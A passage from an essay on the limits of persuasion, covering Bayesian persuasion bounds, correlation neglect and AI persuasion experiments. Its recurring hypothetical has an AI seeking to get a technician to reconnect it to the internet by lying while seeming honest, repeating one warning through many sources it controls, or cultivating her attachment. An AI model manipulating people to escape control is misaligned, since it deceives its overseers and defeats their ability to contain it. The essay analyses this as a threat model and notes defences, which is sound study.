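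Mercier's argument is strongest when someone openly asks people to give up something that matters to them. It is weaker when people have no reason to be suspicious, as with the analysts who followed their AI agent in the farming study. Our vigilance also evolved for dealing with humans. When a person answers your question with 600 carefully chosen words, the effort is a reasonable sign that they care about the answer. An AI can write that much to everyone with almost no effort. Until people learn to ignore such signs, an AI could have an advantage over human persuaders that our vigilance did not evolve to counter.

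### Ten words

The economist Bryan Caplan said in an interview with Rob Wiblin of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that even the greatest intelligence in the universe couldn't "construct 10 words that will make me kill myself". Wiblin agreed that there are limits to how far anyone can manipulate people, but was unsure where they lie.

Caplan is very probably right about himself, mainly because his example has a stranger ask for the thing a healthy person is least willing to do, with no time to build a relationship first. The small number of words matters less. "Your daughter has had an accident. Come to the hospital" is also ten words, and it would make almost any parent leave work at once, because the parent already cares about the child more than about anything else that afternoon.

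With more time and a vulnerable listener, words can contribute even to suicide. In 2017, a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for urging her boyfriend, who was already suicidal, to kill himself. They had been exchanging messages for a long time. So the claim about ten words is weak evidence about what an AI could do with ten thousand, though it does count against the idea that some short sequence of words would work on anyone, whatever they wanted.

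### The limit for a rational listener

Economists have worked out exactly how far a persuader can move someone who reasons perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can choose any kind of investigation, but he has to report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

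Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because 30% is below 50%. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. He designs an investigation that reports "guilty" for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge hears "guilty", she knows there is a 30 in 60 chance that it's true, which is just enough to convict. She convicts 60 people, even though she knows that half of them are innocent.

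No investigation can do better than that. The judge's estimates after hearing the results must average out to the 30% she started with, because evidence that raises a rational person's estimate in some cases has to lower it in others. Let P be the share of cases in which she convicts. In those cases her estimate is at least 0.5, and in the rest it is at least 0. The average is therefore at least 0.5 × P, so

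0.5 × P ≤ 0.3, which gives P ≤ 0.6

In general, the persuader's chance of success is at most the probability the listener first assigns to the claim, divided by the probability at which she would act. Suppose an AI wants a technician to reconnect it to the internet and claims that patients will die otherwise. If she initially thinks there is a 1% chance that this is true and would act at 50%, the AI's chance of persuading her is at most 0.01/0.5, or 2%. The more harm she could do by acting on a false claim, the more certain she should be before she acts.

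| Initial estimate | Acts at 50% | Acts at 90% | Acts at 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 60% | 33% | 30% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| 1% | 2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

These limits don't depend on how intelligent the persuader is. In the right-hand column, the best possible persuader does hardly better than someone who always tells the truth. This should reassure anyone guarding something important, as long as they reason like the judge.

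The limit also depends on the initial estimate being accurate. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* shows that when a persuader and a listener start with different beliefs, the persuader may be able to gain where it otherwise couldn't. If 60% of defendants were guilty but the judge believed only 30% were, the same investigation would convict all of the guilty and three sevenths of the innocent, or 77% of defendants. An AI that knows many surprising truths could therefore exceed the limit honestly.

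### How manipulation gets round the limit

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can't lie. The model usually assumes that the persuader commits in advance to what it will report in every situation (Kamenica, 2019). An AI needn't make that commitment, but a listener who knows that it might lie will discount what it tells her. Lying helps only if she wrongly believes that the AI's reports are honest. The AI can then report the most convincing result every time, and the limit of 2% rises to 100%. An AI trying to get the technician to reconnect it would therefore gain more from a reputation for honesty than from a clever argument.

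Repetition can have a similar effect. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) considers a listener who doesn't realise that several messages may come from the same source. It proves that a persuader with an unlimited number of messages can make this listener believe anything the persuader wants.

Suppose a warning appears 60% of the time when the technician's patients really are in danger and 40% of the time when they aren't. Seeing it once should multiply the odds of danger by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If she starts at odds of 1 to 99, her estimate should rise from 1% to only about 1.5%. But if she sees the same warning in twelve places and counts each as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by 1.5¹², or about 130. Her estimate rises to 57%, and she reconnects the AI. Since the warning appears 40% of the time even when nobody is in danger, the AI now succeeds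 about 40% of the time instead of 2%.

The technician could protect herself by checking where each warning came from. That is hard if an AI controls much of what she reads, as it did for the imaginary politician whose half a dozen sources all went back to one system.

Manipulation can also change what the listener wants. The judge's 50% standard follows from what she cares about, which is fixed in the model. If the technician becomes fond of the AI and starts to care about its survival, she may be willing to reconnect it on a 10% chance that its story is true. The limit then rises from 2% to 10% without any change in the evidence. Guilt, fear and flattery can work the same way.

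An AI that used all of these methods would have no fixed mathematical limit. But real people also differ from the judge in ways that protect them. They may refuse to listen, ask a colleague, or follow a rule against reconnecting the system no matter what anyone tells them. Such a rule is very hard to argue with, because someone who follows it isn't weighing the evidence.

### How far could more claims take an AI?

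The British experiments also allow a rough estimate of how far persuasion by information alone could go. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and had an effect of 13.9 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the slowed-down AI, which made about 12 claims, was 4.2 points less persuasive, which puts its effect at 9.7 points.

Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.62 doublings. If the whole difference came from the number of claims, each doubling added 4.2/1.62, or about 2.6 pp. The effect of any other number of claims would then be

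effect = 13.9 + 2.6 × log₂(claims/37)

The table shows how many claims this formula requires for larger effects. It assumes that the AI keeps using about 49 words per claim and that people read 240 words a minute.

| Effect | Claims | Words | Reading time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13.9 pp | 37 | 1,800 | 8 minutes |
| 20 pp | 190 | 9,200 | 40 minutes |
| 25 pp | 730 | 35,000 | 2.5 hours |
| 30 pp | 2,800 | 135,000 | 9 hours |
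| 40 pp | 41,000 | 2 million | 140 hours |

The AI would have to make about 75 times as many claims to roughly double its effect to 30 percentage points. That many claims would fill a long novel, and few people would read that much about road charges. Most would also forget the early claims before they reached the last ones, and the AI would run out of good arguments well before it had made that many claims.

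The exact figures are very uncertain. The gap of 4.2 pp could plausibly be anything from 2.8 to 5.5 pp, which would put the number of claims needed for 30 pp anywhere from about 1,000 to 24,000. The formula also fits the humans badly. It predicts an effect of about 6 pp for the four or five claims that the coached debaters made, but their actual effect was 9.7 pp. A future AI that chose its claims better might also get a larger effect from each one, and reach 30 pp with far fewer. The slowed-down AI also differed in speed and message length, and the formula is extrapolated a long way, from 37 claims to 2,800.

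Even with the most favourable of these figures, the gains shrink quickly. An AI that relies on giving people more information will probably reach a point where further effort achieves very little, and the best current systems may be close to it. Better models would choose facts more carefully and explain them more clearly, but readers would have no more time or attention to give them.

This limit doesn't apply to trust or attachment. In these experiments everyone talked to a stranger, usually for about 15 minutes, so the formula describes the effect of changing the number of claims while the relationship stays the same. A patient who ignored dozens of articles recommending an operation may agree to it because her doctor of twenty years recommends it in one sentence. Friendship similarly helped persuade the missionary's early converts. Researchers would have to measure how that kind of influence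 grows over months or years of contact to estimate its limit, and they have no such measurements for any AI.
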